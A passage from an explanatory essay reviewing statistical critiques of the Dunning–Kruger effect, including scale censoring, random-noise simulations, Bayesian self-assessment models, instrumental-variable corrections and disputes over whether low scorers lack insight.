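Dunning can partly defend his account by pointing out that people's estimates of their rank depend on what they think of others. A top performer who ranks herself too low may still know exactly which of her answers are right. Kruger and Dunning had already said that skilled people misjudge others. But the noise-plus-bias model predicts that unskilled people will judge their rank more accurately than skilled people do, and Kruger and Dunning's account does not.

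This model depends on how hard a task seems, which can differ from how hard it is. For example, the bottom quarter of participants solved almost none of Kruger and Dunning's card puzzles but thought they had solved more than half, presumably because the puzzles look simple and the wrong cards look right. Such a task is riskier for self-escalation than an obviously hard one, because people have less reason to think anyone else would do better. A different risk on obviously hard tasks is that very able people may hand work to colleagues who are less likely to get it right.

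### What the ends of the scale do

The econometricians Magnus and Peresetsky think a scale with a top and a bottom is enough to produce the pattern. A student who usually scores 95 out of 100 can't predict much more than that but can easily predict much less, so her predictions will on average be too low. For the same reason, the predictions of a student who usually scores 5 will on average be too high.

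Magnus and Peresetsky tested this on 665 second-year economics students in Moscow. The students took a statistics exam in two parts and, after the first part, predicted their total grade out of 100. Anyone whose prediction came within three points earned a bonus point, and 97% of students took part. They used only the second of each year's three exams, because by the third many students had worked out how to exploit the bonus. The pass mark was 25, so a student who predicted between 21 and 27 could turn a grade of 24 into a pass.

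These students' grades averaged 39.8 and their predictions 38.6, so they were not optimistic overall. Magnus and Peresetsky then shifted each year's predictions so that their average equalled the average grade. This removed any general over- or underconfidence, leaving only the question of whether errors vary with the grade.

Their model starts with a private prediction, y*, which equals the student's actual grade, x, plus a random error, e. The error averages zero and has the same spread for everyone, so weak students judge themselves no worse than strong ones. The prediction that the student writes down, y, has to fit on the scale:

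- y = 0 if y* is 0 or less
- y = y* if y* is between 0 and 100
- y = 100 if y* is more than 100

Statisticians call this censoring. In the middle of the scale, errors upwards and downwards cancel out. Near either end, the limit cuts off large errors on one side only, which pulls the average prediction towards the middle. The pull is weak unless the errors are large, as this table of average predictions shows:

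| Actual grade | Standard deviation of errors: 13 points | Standard deviation of errors: 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 15 |
| 20 | 20 | 25 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 80 | 75 |
| 95 | 92 | 85 |

No student predicts a grade of 0 or 100, so Magnus and Peresetsky's final model replaces those two predictions with random values inside the limits. This bends the ends of the curve further, producing the familiar S-shape, in which weak students overestimate their grades and strong students underestimate theirs.

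The weak point of this explanation is the size of the errors it requires. Magnus and Peresetsky first estimated the errors' standard deviation by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed data most probable. The estimate was about 12.7 points, close to the roughly 13 points for the students' real errors. But the resulting curve matched the average predictions well only for students with low grades. To get a curve that followed the averages almost perfectly at every grade level, Magnus and Peresetsky had to raise the standard deviation to 29.6, more than twice that of the real errors.

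The poor fit at the top may not mean much, since only 14% of the students scored above 60. At the bottom, the model fits reasonably well with realistic errors, so the limits of the scale may explain the modest overestimation by weak students in this class. They can't explain overestimation as large as that in the original experiments. In the version of the model with fixed limits, people who score below the middle of the scale never on average predict a score above it, however large their errors, yet the bottom quarter on the card puzzles guessed 5.5 out of 10. A guess that high also requires general optimism, which Magnus and Peresetsky had removed from their data.

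They conclude that the pattern is real but "does not reflect human nature". This goes too far, because their model assumes the errors without explaining them. Some of the error came from the exam, since the students hadn't yet seen half the questions. The rest presumably came from the students not knowing how well they had answered the other half, or how well prepared they were, which is the kind of ignorance the dispute is about.

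### Invented people

Several critics have reproduced the pattern with simulated data. In an early example from 2002, which Replication Index quotes, Ackerman, Beier and Bowen generated 500 pairs of random numbers with a correlation of .19. One number in each pair stood for a person's knowledge and the other for that person's self-report of it. The bottom quarter averaged 1.22 standard deviations below the mean in knowledge but only 0.21 below it in self-reports. The top quarter averaged 1.36 above the mean in knowledge and 0.27 above it in self-reports. A researcher who took the numbers for real data would have reported highly significant overestimation at the bottom and underestimation at the top.

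Other researchers also removed the correlation. In *Random Number Simulations Reveal How Random Noise Affects the Measurements*, Nuhfer, Cogan and colleagues (2016) used random numbers to find out which kinds of graph create misleading patterns. They advised against the kind Kruger and Dunning used, which plots averages by quarter. Eric Gaze, a mathematician on that team, later described a simple version for general readers in an article that Fortune republished from The Conversation (Gaze, 2023). He and his colleagues invented 1,154 people and gave each a random test score and a random opinion of their own rank. On average, the bottom quarter outperformed 12.5% of the group but thought they had outperformed 50%, an overestimate of 37.5 percentage points.

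The simulated people don't quite reproduce the real graph. Because they have no general optimism, their top quarter underestimate themselves by 37.5 points, as much as the bottom quarter overestimate themselves. The real top quarters in 1999 underestimated themselves by only 11 to 19 points. Still, the simulation shows that the bottom quarter can make a large error without having any special defect.

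Blair Fix, who writes the blog Economics from the Top Down, made a stronger claim in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation*. Call a person's test score x and their self-assessment y. Readers of the Dunning–Kruger graph look at the gap between the two, y − x, and ask how it changes as x increases. Since x is on both sides of the comparison, Fix argues, they are partly correlating x with itself. When x and y are unrelated random numbers with the same spread, the correlation between y − x and x is about −.71, which in a psychology experiment would look like a major discovery. Fix concludes that the effect "has nothing to do with human psychology". (Statisticians normally keep the word "autocorrelation" for something else, the correlation of a series with its own earlier values.)

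The first reader to comment on the post found the flaw in Fix's assumption that random data exclude the Dunning–Kruger effect by design. If self-assessments are random, the worst and best performers have the same expectations of themselves, so nobody has any self-knowledge. Without the effect, people would know how good they were, so y would equal x and the gap would be zero for everyone. Random data can show that the pattern does not require low scorers to be *worse* than high scorers at judging themselves, but not that people judge themselves well, because the data describe people who can't judge themselves at all.

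Subtracting scores from self-assessments also does not always produce a correlation with the scores. The gap falls as scores rise only if self-assessments rise by less than one point, on average, for each extra point of score. If they rise by one point on average, the gap is uncorrelated with the score, however much individuals vary. The negative correlation that Fix found means that the slope of self-assessment against score is less than 1. That can be an important fact about people, though luck in the scores can make the slope look shallower than it is.

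In *How Random Noise and a Graphical Convention Subverted Behavioral Scientists' Explanations* (2017), Nuhfer, Fleisher and colleagues reject the idea that real self-assessments are random, because their 1,154 participants could tell a good deal about their own competence. Each participant took a 25-question test of science literacy and rated their ability to answer each question. To avoid using the same test score both to group people and to measure their error, the researchers sorted them by academic rank. First- and second-year undergraduates overestimated themselves by an average of 2.1 percentage points, and professors underestimated themselves by 2.4. At every rank, people overestimated and underestimated themselves about equally often.

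This is much better evidence for self-knowledge than any simulation, but academic rank is a crude measure of skill. About 11% of the newer undergraduates scored in the top quarter, and about a quarter of the professors did not. When a group contains both strong and weak scorers, overestimates by the weak ones can cancel out underestimates by the strong ones and make the average look accurate. The results make it unlikely that beginners as a class are wildly overconfident about science literacy, but they are less informative about the worst beginners. Professors' errors also varied less than undergraduates' did, so the critics' own data are consistent with a link between skill and accurate self-assessment.

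Gaze reports that in the bottom quarter of scorers in this research, 16.5% significantly overestimated themselves and 3.9% significantly underestimated themselves, while nearly 80% were fairly accurate. These figures are hard to reconcile with the popular idea that incompetent people don't know they are incompetent. But significant overestimates were still about four times as common as significant underestimates. Some of that imbalance is unavoidable near the bottom of a scale, but it matters if low scorers are supposed to ask for help, because a system that relied on them to come forward would miss the one in six who were overconfident.

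*Unskilled but Aware of It* (Nuhfer and Fleisher, 2026), the newest study from this group, compared 11,229 real scores on the science literacy test with 11,229 simulated sets of random guesses. Each participant had also given an overall self-rating after the test. Nuhfer and Fleisher estimate that at least 90% of participants took the test seriously, judged themselves imperfectly but reasonably well, and were as likely to underestimate themselves as to overestimate. Participants who answered at random without engaging could account for nearly all the gross overestimates. Nuhfer and Fleisher conclude that the Dunning–Kruger effect is an illusion produced by probability, and that the number of low scorers who knew they had done badly counts against the dual-burden account.

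The test had low stakes, so some people plausibly clicked through it without reading. But the comparison shows only that careless guessers could have produced the extreme overestimates. People who guess out of boredom or ignorance get similar scores, and if they all rate themselves highly, they look the same in the data. There is reason to exclude only the bored participants, because those who know too little to answer and think they did well are the people Kruger and Dunning were describing.

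## The view that the pattern comes from reasonable guessing under uncertainty

A student leaves a 20-question test with only a vague idea of how it went. Some answers that felt right may be wrong, and a few of her guesses may be right. If she usually gets about 13 on tests like this, a sensible estimate of her score lies somewhere between 13 and what today's impression suggests.

The Bayesian explanation of the Dunning–Kruger pattern is that it can arise even when nobody reasons badly. Bayesian reasoning means starting from a prior belief and revising it as evidence comes in, with larger revisions for more reliable evidence. People who did badly lower their usual expectation, but not all the way to their actual score, so they guess too high. People who did well raise theirs, but also not far enough, so they guess too low.

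### A prior belief and one noisy impression

Suppose the student's prior belief about her score is a bell curve centred on 13, with a standard deviation of 3. Her impression of today's test is right on average but contains random error. Her best estimate is then

estimate = 13 + w × (impression − 13)

where w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance).

If the error has a standard deviation of 3, w is 9 ÷ (9 + 9) = 0.5, and she should move halfway from 13 towards her impression. If it has a standard deviation of 6, w is 9 ÷ (9 + 36) = 0.2, and she should move only a fifth of the way. On average, students like her will make these estimates:

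| True score | Estimate with a fairly clear impression (w = 0.5) | Estimate with a vague impression (w = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.0 | 11.4 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 12.4 |
| 13 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| 18 | 15.5 | 14.0 |

The errors become lopsided if the test is harder than people expected. Suppose the class averages 10 instead of the expected 13, and everyone has a fairly clear impression of how they did. A student who scores 5 will overestimate by 4 points, while one who scores 15 will underestimate by only 1. This looks like the original graph, but the cause here is an unexpectedly hard test rather than vanity.

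Students could avoid the pattern by reporting their raw impressions, but their self-estimates would be less accurate. When the impression is vague and the prior is accurate, a student who reports the raw impression is typically off by 6 points, compared with 2.7 for one who combines it with the prior. Members of a group that shows no Dunning–Kruger pattern can therefore estimate their own performance less accurately than members of a group that shows a strong one.

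Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Study Report*, got a similar result from simulated people. When they gave the self-estimates random errors twice as widely spread as the skill itself, but no pull towards the average, the pattern did not appear. It appeared when they added the pull. They illustrate the pull with someone playing darts for the first time, who reasonably assumes that he is about average. Three misses should lower his estimate of his skill slightly, and a hundred should lower it a lot.

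They also separate this pattern from the "fake" one that luck in the test scores produces. In the Bayesian account, the student is mistaken even if the test is perfect, so the error is in her own estimate. Better evidence about her answers would reduce it.

### Where the starting point comes from

The pull towards a prior explains why estimates vary too little, but not why they centre on about the 65th percentile, since someone who knows nothing about her rank in a group should start at the 50th.

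In Greenberg and Cobeta's own study, 1,817 Americans took intelligence tests and guessed how many of 100 people like them they would beat. On average, the bottom quarter put themselves at the 63rd percentile and the top quarter at the 70th. To match these guesses, the simulation had to include both the pull towards the average and a bonus of 6 IQ points for everyone, which Greenberg and Cobeta regard as an irrational bias. The match only weakly supports their explanation, because the pull sets the slope of the line relating guesses to scores, the bonus sets its height, and two adjustable numbers can reproduce almost any gently rising line. Greenberg and Cobeta also accept that noise in their IQ test flattened the line somewhat.

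Moore and Healy mathematically model a version without such a bias in *Bayesian Overconfidence*. They treat each score as the sum of how easy the task is and a personal component, made up of ability and luck. Someone who does worse than expected can't tell how much of the shortfall is personal, so she lowers her estimate of her own score only part of the way to her actual score, and lowers her estimate of other people's scores by less. This would explain why, on hard tasks, people usually overestimate their own scores yet rank themselves too low.

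Grieco and Hogarth tested the Bayesian account in four experiments. It predicted people's estimates of their own scores but did poorly at predicting how they placed themselves against others. They found no overconfidence in placement, even on easy tasks, and extreme underconfidence when people chose between several alternatives. The account therefore has better support for scores than for ranks, which weakens it as an explanation of the best-known Dunning–Kruger graphs, because those show ranks.

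### Why a rational person can look overconfident

Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, makes a more general argument that does not depend on any particular theory of how people form their estimates. Overconfidence is a fault when people are surer than their evidence warrants. Researchers can't observe what the evidence warrants, so they count right answers instead. If someone is 80% sure of each answer but only 60% are right, researchers infer that the person is too sure. Dorst asks when this inference is justified.

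Even a perfectly rational person can be certain to look miscalibrated. Suppose an urn holds 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones, and someone draws a coin at random and tosses it ten times. Before the draw, they should be 60% confident that each toss will land heads, but either all ten will land heads or none will.

Dorst, a philosopher, accepts that this case is contrived and that the inference often works. If all we know about someone is that he got 70% of the answers he was 80% confident in right, we should suspect him of overconfidence. The inference is less reliable when we also know his total score, because he didn't know it when he gave his answers. A surprisingly low score suggests that he was unlucky in the questions he got, in ways he couldn't foresee.

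To show this, Dorst simulated an expert who knows each coin's exact bias, from 50% to 100%, and reports it as her confidence in her prediction. Over all the simulated tests, her confidence matched her accuracy perfectly. But on tests where only 60% of her predictions came true, her average confidence was 72.7%, and on tests where 90% came true, it was 77%. She lowers her confidence when she sees that more coins than usual have weak biases, but she can't adjust for bad luck in tosses that haven't happened yet.

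Dunning–Kruger studies sort people by score, which is like picking out the tests on which an expert did badly and asking why she was too sure of herself. Dorst (2020), in *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, a draft of the same work, therefore concluded that we should expect the pattern from rational people. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) draws a related conclusion from the finding that people are more overconfident on harder tasks. Any given task is harder for less able people, so they should be more overconfident about it.

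This shows that the pattern can appear without a fault in reasoning, but real people may still have one. In Dorst's experiment, 200 Americans judged which of two large US cities had more people. They were 79.8% confident on average and got 68.0% right. On the harder questions, they were 75.1% confident and got 45.2% right, which is worse than chance. Their confidence tracked their accuracy less closely than it did for simulated people who were perfectly rational. A simulation of people who were rational on average came close to the real results, but only if their confidence strayed from the rational level with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Even then, it almost never produced scores as low as the real ones. Another simulation, in which some people's evidence was more misleading than others', did better with half as much error, but Dorst had seen the data before deciding that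 it suited the experiment.

Being rational in this sense also does little to protect people from mistakes they don't notice. One of Dorst's examples is Georgie, whose teacher gave her an outdated geography textbook. She reasonably trusts it, but she will get many answers wrong and has no reason to ask anyone to check them.

### A model of how people mark their own work

The Bayesian account and the dual-burden account can both be true. In the worked example, the student's estimate depended on how noisy her impression was. If weak students have noisier impressions than strong ones, they should stay closer to their prior, and they will overestimate themselves more even though they are reasoning well. They would still have a dual burden, so the dispute is partly about whether everyone's impressions are equally noisy.

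Jansen and colleagues built a model to find out. It starts with the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, which gives the chance of a right answer from a person's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, β:

P(right) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β))

The chance of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals the question's difficulty and about 73% when ability is one unit higher. Here θ stands for what people believe about their ability, which they try to work out from the test. Each question had five options, so the model also allows for a one-in-five chance of guessing right.

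People can't always tell whether an answer was right, so the model adds an error rate, ε, which is the chance of misjudging one's own answer:

P(believes it was right) = (1 − ε) × P(right) + ε × (1 − P(right))

At ε = 0 people judge perfectly which of their answers are right, and at ε = 0.5 they do no better than a coin toss. If ε is 0.4, someone with a 25% chance of getting each question right will believe, on average, that 45% of their answers were right, and someone with a 75% chance will believe that 55% were. The number of answers that felt right is then poor evidence of ability, so a rational person will mostly rely on the prior.

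That prior is a bell curve for θ with a mean of μθ and a fixed standard deviation of 1. The model combines it with the evidence from the test and turns the result into an expected score. Three numbers control the curve of estimated score against true score:

- **μθ**, the prior mean, moves the whole curve. If people start out more optimistic, they overestimate more at every score.
- **ε** sets the slope. The more often people misjudge their answers, the flatter the curve becomes.
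- **α** bends the curve. It appears only in a rival version of the model, where ε = ε₀ − α × (score ÷ maximum score), so that low scorers misjudge their answers more often than high scorers. This adds to the overestimation at the bottom.

The simpler version, in which ε is the same for everyone, can produce the usual pattern if μθ is high enough, so the pattern alone can't show which version is right. The two versions differ in the exact shape of the curve, mostly at its ends, where any study has the fewest people.

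An earlier paper provides some evidence that ε measures what it should. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2018), in *Modeling the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, gave 100 people a hard logic test and after each question told half of them whether their answer was right. The fitted ε was 0.4 without feedback and 0 with it. The correlation between people's estimates and their scores was 0.44 without feedback and 0.89 with it.

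The same paper compared the two versions of the model on data from 226 other people and found that they performed almost equally well. It used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which falls as a model fits the data better and rises with each extra parameter, so lower is better. The simpler version had a BIC of 1,281.60 and the other had 1,282.26.

### The two large replications

Jansen and colleagues then repeated two of the 1999 studies with far more people. They recruited Americans online in June 2019, paid them a flat fee, and used the closest questions to the originals that Kruger and Dunning could supply. After answering 20 questions, participants estimated how many they had got right.

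| | Grammar | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 3,515 | 3,543 |
| Average score out of 20 | 10.17 | 9.45 |
| Average estimated score | 12.49 | 10.86 |
| Same ε for everyone: fitted values | ε = 0.40, μθ = 0.05 | ε = 0.45, μθ = −0.10 |
| ε falls as score rises: fitted values | ε₀ = 0.45, α = 0.10, μθ = 0.05 | ε₀ = 0.50, α = 0.15, μθ = −0.15 |
| BIC, same ε for everyone | 19,303.07 | 19,846.55 |
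| BIC, ε falls as score rises | 19,274.29 | 19,797.82 |
| Log Bayes factor for falling ε | 16.14 | 26.15 |

The data from both studies better fit the version in which low scorers are worse at detecting their errors. The log Bayes factor for the grammar data is 16.14, which means those data are about 10 million times more probable if ε falls as scores rise than under the other version. For the logic data it is 26.15, which means they are more than 200 billion times more probable. A curved line also fitted both sets of data better than a straight one, so the bend doesn't depend on the details of the model.

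The fitted priors were modestly optimistic. A μθ near 0 means that, allowing for lucky guesses, people started out expecting about 12 right answers out of 20, while they got around 10.

Dunning cited these results in The Psychologist as support for his original account. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022) replied in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect* that the rival version fits only slightly better and that its extra assumption explains only a small part of the pattern, at the extremes of ability. The difference between the two versions was invisible when Jansen and colleagues plotted their data by quartile, as Kruger and Dunning had.

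They are right that the effect is small. Letting ε fall as scores rise reduced the model's total squared error by 1.0% for grammar and 1.6% for logic. The Bayes factors are huge because a tiny improvement adds up over 3,500 people. They measure how strongly the data favor one version of the model over the other, not how much better it fits. According to the fitted values, someone who got 5 of the 20 grammar questions right misjudged 42.5% of their own answers, and someone who got 15 right misjudged 37.5%. For logic, the figures are about 46% and 39%.

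The plot by quarter is weaker evidence than it looks, because it reduces thousands of people to four averages and hides the ends of the curve, where the two versions differ most. Even in the simpler version, with ε at 0.40 or 0.45, everyone is only slightly better than chance at judging their own answers. If that were literally true, the main problem with self-escalation would be that almost nobody can tell which answers need checking.

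### What one estimate per person can show

There is good reason not to take those values of ε literally. Jansen and colleagues analysed one estimate from each person, their guess at their total score after the test, and never asked anyone to judge whether a particular answer was right. They inferred ε from the shape of a curve drawn across thousands of people, and other things can produce the same shape.

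How firmly people hold their prior beliefs could also explain the low scorers' results. Jansen and colleagues show that an ε of 0.35 with the usual prior gives nearly the same curve as an ε of 0 with a prior half as wide. In the second case, people know exactly which answers they got wrong but are slow to change their opinion of themselves. The low scorers in the replications might therefore be more stubborn than the high scorers, but no worse at spotting mistakes. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge this, although their abstract says that low performers are less able to tell whether they are correct. The difference matters for review because a stubborn person who can spot mistakes could still pick out the answers a colleague should check, while someone who can't spot them could not.

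The model also gives everyone the same prior mean, though people presumably don't all expect the same score. In the 2018 experiments, people's predictions before the test correlated somewhat with their scores when they got no feedback (.32 in one experiment and .18 in the other). Participants in the large replications made such predictions too, but the analysis left those predictions out.

Lucky guesses can also make weaker students look worse at judging their own answers. Suppose a student knows 2 of the 20 answers, guesses the other 18, and assumes that every guess was wrong. On average 3.6 of the guesses will be right, so she misjudges 18% of her answers. A student who knows 15 answers and guesses 5 in the same way will misjudge one on average, or 5%. Both students can tell exactly which answers they know, yet the weaker one has a higher error rate. A fall in ε as scores rise would therefore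 not be enough to show that weak students lack insight.

The replications show only that the simplest version of the reasonable-guessing account is incomplete. If everyone had the same prior and the same error rate, the curve would have had a slightly different shape. That version still accounts for most of what Jansen and colleagues could explain, and the small remainder has several possible causes, including the one that Dunning and Kruger proposed.

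A single estimate also doesn't show how sure people are of it. The student with the vague impression who scored 5 would guess about 11, but if she is rational, she will know she could easily be 3 points off in either direction and should welcome a second opinion. Another student might also guess 11 because her wrong answers all looked right to her, and see no need for one. These two students look the same on the Dunning–Kruger graph. To tell them apart, researchers need to ask people how confident they are in each answer, as McIntosh and colleagues later did. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths have since extended their approach to confidence that people report during a task, in *A rational model of sequential self-assessment*.

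## Whether the pattern survives correction for noisy test scores

A student who has bad luck on a test looks both less skilled and more overconfident than she is, so luck must produce some of the Dunning–Kruger pattern. If luck produced the whole pattern, there would be nothing left for the dual-burden and reasonable-guessing accounts to explain. Researchers can find out how much of the pattern luck doesn't explain by giving each person a second test, on which their luck is unrelated to their luck on the first.

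### How a second test takes out the luck

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Since luck raises a student's score and lowers her measured overestimation by the same amount,

covariance(overestimation, score) = covariance(overconfidence, skill) − variance(luck)

The last term is the distortion.

Now suppose the students have also taken another test of the same skill. Luck on that test has nothing to do with luck on this one, so it drops out:

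- covariance(overestimation, second score) = covariance(overconfidence, skill)
- covariance(score, second score) = variance(skill)

Dividing the first line by the second gives the change in overconfidence for each extra point of skill, which is what researchers would find if they could observe skill directly. Economists call the second score an instrumental variable. In practice, they use it to predict each student's first score and then measure how overestimation changes with the predicted score. A student who guesses badly in the exam gets a lower first score but not a lower predicted score.

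In 2002, Krueger and Mueller had tried a simpler correction, using the second test itself as the measure of skill. This also keeps the luck in one score from counting twice, but luck affects the second score too. Some of the people who score lowest on it are average performers who had a bad day, and including them makes a real effect look smaller. Feld and colleagues suggest that this is why Krueger and Mueller found no sign of the effect. The difficult tests in the 2002 study were so noisy that a true slope of −0.6 would look like −0.1.

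Dunning and his colleagues took another approach, first in Kruger and Dunning's 2002 reply and then in *Why the Unskilled Are Unaware* (Ehrlinger and colleagues, 2008). They adjusted for the test's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill. Dunning says that the effect "remains quite robust" after these adjustments, without giving a figure. According to Feld and colleagues, Ehrlinger's team regressed overestimation on the test score and divided the slope by the reliability, which would make the distortion worse. This table shows what each method would find, on average, if luck made up half the variation in scores on both tests:

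| Method | If the true slope is −0.6 | If the true slope is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| One test, no correction | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Second test used as the measure of skill | −0.3 | 0 |
| Uncorrected slope divided by reliability | −1.6 | −1.0 |
| Second test used as an instrumental variable | −0.6 | 0 |

Dividing by reliability is a sound way to correct the slope that relates people's estimates to their scores, because luck only flattens that slope. But the same correction, applied to the slope that relates overestimation to scores, can turn no effect into an enormous one. So if Feld and colleagues described the 2008 adjustment correctly, it can't show that the pattern is more than luck.

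Ehrlinger and colleagues also offered people money for accurate estimates, and poor performers still overestimated themselves. This answers the objection that people boast or don't bother to think when nothing depends on their answer, but not the objection about luck. A student whose score was lowered by bad luck will look overconfident however much money she is offered.

### What happened in one economics exam

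Feld and colleagues applied the instrumental-variable method to a second-year economics course at Maastricht University. Four weeks before the exam, students predicted their grades on a scale from 0 to 10, on which 5.5 is a pass. Anyone who came within a quarter of a point entered a draw for €20 vouchers. The second measure of skill was each student's average first-year grade, typically across eight courses.

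On average, the students expected 7.07 and got 6.45. The table gives the results for a weak student (10th percentile of skill) and a strong one (90th percentile), before and after the correction.

| | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Change in overestimation per extra grade point | −0.77 | −0.60 |
| Weak student's error | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| Strong student's error | −0.4 | −0.2 |

(Feld and colleagues give the weak student's corrected error as 1.41, but their own regression coefficients give 1.80.)

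The correction removed a little over a fifth of the slope. The remaining slope, with a standard error of 0.07, was still far from zero. Feld and colleagues call the corrected effect "substantially smaller". Dunning has described the same result as "somewhat reduced", and in July 2026 he told Nautilus that correcting for regression to the mean "dampens the effect only a little".

Dunning's description is fair for this exam, but it can't hold for tests in general, because how much the correction weakens the pattern depends on how noisy the test is. The two slopes imply that luck made up about 42% of the variation in the Maastricht grades. On Krueger and Mueller's difficult tests, the figure would be 83%. On those tests, people whose overconfidence was unrelated to their skill would show an uncorrected slope of −0.83, steeper than the one in Maastricht.

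The method also works only if luck in the first-year grades is unrelated to luck in the exam and to the students' confidence. The first condition seems safe, since the last of those grades was at least eight months old. The second is less certain, because good luck in the first year may have made students more confident. That would make the corrected effect look too small, so Feld and colleagues treat −0.60 as a lower bound on its size. A bigger worry is that the analysis covers 67 of the 89 students on the course, and some of the missing ones had dropped out or skipped the class in which the others made their predictions.

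The correction removes luck in the score, but it doesn't remove the other source of regression to the mean, the loose relationship between people's skill and their beliefs about it. McIntosh and Della Sala therefore accept that the pattern survives and say they would expect it to. The pattern that survived in Maastricht could reflect a dual burden, but it could equally reflect students sensibly keeping their estimates close to a prior expectation.

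It is even compatible with students who knew a good deal about where they stood. Feld and colleagues' summary figures imply that predictions correlated about .54 with exam grades and about .7 with skill itself. But half of the predictions fell between 6.5 and 7.5, while the middle half of the grades ran from 5.1 to 7.8. Weak students predicted lower grades than strong ones, but not nearly low enough. A tutor who took the predictions at face value would have missed many students who were about to fail, but offering help to those with the lowest predictions would have worked fairly well.

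### Looking for a bend in the line

For Feld and colleagues, the Dunning–Kruger effect is any drop in overconfidence as skill rises. In *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) use a stricter definition, under which the effect exists only if having less ability makes people worse at judging their own ability.

They therefore looked for a pattern that regression and general optimism would not produce. If scores and errors follow bell curves, luck and weak self-knowledge flatten the line relating self-estimates to scores, and optimism raises it, but none of these bends the line or makes the estimates scatter more widely at one end. If low scorers have a special difficulty judging themselves, their estimates should scatter more than other people's, and the line should be flatter at the bottom than at the top.

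Gignac and Zajenkowski had data on 929 people who took an intelligence test and marked one of 25 boxes to show how intelligent they thought they were compared with others. To check whether the scatter in these self-estimates varied with IQ, they used the Glejser test, which correlates IQ with each estimate's distance from the fitted line, in either direction. The correlation was −.05, which is close to zero. They also found no curve in the relationship between IQ and self-estimates.

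The result on scatter is less damaging to Dunning than it looks, and the missing bend is better evidence against him. If everyone in the bottom quarter on Kruger and Dunning's card puzzles had guessed 5.5 out of 10 after solving almost none, their estimates would have had no scatter, but all of them would have been badly wrong. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, notes that Gignac himself later questioned whether the Glejser test suits this purpose.

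Hiller's main objection was to the way Gignac and Zajenkowski turned the boxes into IQ scores. They gave the first box an IQ of 40 and added five points for each box after that, up to 160. Hiller thinks people were more likely to have something like percentiles in mind:

| Box marked | IQ assigned by Gignac and Zajenkowski | Percentile of that IQ | IQ suggested by Hiller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 0.4 | 86 |
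| 10 | 85 | 16 | 95 |
| 13 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 20 | 135 | 99 | 112 |
| 23 | 150 | 99.96 | 119 |

Someone with an IQ of 115.5 who marks box 23 overestimates their IQ by 34.5 points on the original conversion but by only 3.5 on Hiller's. He argues that the original conversion exaggerated the errors of able people and hid those of less able people, which made the two groups' errors look equal. As indirect evidence, he notes that the study's highest-IQ participants overestimated themselves on average, whereas top scorers usually underestimate themselves. He admits that he had not tested what people meant by their answers.

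Hiller's examples concern the distance between a person's estimate and their true IQ. The Glejser test uses the distance from the fitted line, so stretching or shrinking the whole scale evenly affects neither the test nor whether the line bends. From box 8 to box 20, each step on Hiller's scale adds between 1.5 and 1.9 IQ points, which is close to an even shrinking of the original. His conversion could therefore change the result only if many people had chosen boxes near the ends. *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023), a reply to Hiller, reports that reanalyzing the same data with his conversion again gave no evidence for the effect. The reply also discusses the one earlier study in which people rated their intelligence as a percentile, which largely failed to support the effect too.

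Dunning made the same complaint to Nautilus in 2026, calling the assumptions behind the conversion "pretty big". The reanalysis answers that complaint. But he also said he wouldn't ask people about anything as broad as intelligence, and that objection is stronger. People rating their general intelligence may be thinking of their school grades or their job, whereas the dual-burden account is about how they judge the answers they have just given.

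In *Reevaluating the Dunning-Kruger effect*, Dunkel, Nedelec and van der Linden (2023) ran the same tests on new data and found an effect that was statistically significant but minimal. Their measure of self-assessed intelligence was crude because it combined just two questions, one with six possible answers and one with four.

Gignac (2024), in *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, tried to estimate how large the effect is and how many people it affects. He fitted a straight line to the data, and also a LOESS curve, which follows the local average at each level of ability without assuming any shape. Where the curve lies above the line at low ability, low scorers overestimate themselves by more than the general trend predicts, and he counted only this excess as the effect.

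He applied the method to two samples of about 3,500 people, one tested on grammar and the other on logical reasoning. These samples match the replications by Jansen and colleagues in size and subject. The excess reached at most 7 to 9 percentile points, and only in about 0.2% of participants, or roughly seven people per sample, all of whom scored no better than chance. He also found that scores at the extremes were unreliable, so even that small excess is hard to interpret. He concludes that no proper analysis is likely to show a meaningful effect in an appreciable part of the population.

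That conclusion is well supported for the bend. But we can infer little from it about how much low scorers overestimate themselves, because Gignac's method attributes any straight-line pattern to other causes. Even if the line were so flat that the weakest people placed themselves only slightly below the strongest, the method would show no effect.

The most recent study in this series, *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure, 2025), reached the opposite conclusion. It used a nationally representative group of people whom researchers had followed since their birth in Britain. Its measure of ability combined 18 tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16, so luck on any one test mattered much less than usual. Its measure of self-assessment came from what participants said at 10 and 16 about their schoolwork and about being clever. The study ran the models from both earlier studies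 and found the effect, which it defines as a closer correlation between self-assessed and measured ability among abler people. Men tended to overestimate themselves and women to underestimate themselves, but the effect did not differ by gender.

This measures ability better than a single test does, but the self-assessments are weaker, because a ten-year-old who calls himself clever is mostly repeating what teachers and parents have told him. If schools give more able children clearer feedback, the correlation would rise with ability even if less able children were just as good at judging themselves from the same information.

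### Are the most able the most overconfident?

Two economists, Dawson and de Meza (2026), went further and argued that the original finding is the wrong way round. Their Psychological Review paper, *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, mainly proposes a theory of why overconfidence evolved. It compares self-belief to a peacock's tail, which is such a burden that only a healthy bird can manage it. A novice driver who is certain of his skill will probably crash, while a near-expert who is equally certain usually won't. Ability also determines how far people get once their confidence has won them an opportunity. Since high self-belief harms able people less and benefits them more, the theory predicts that they will be more overconfident than less able people.

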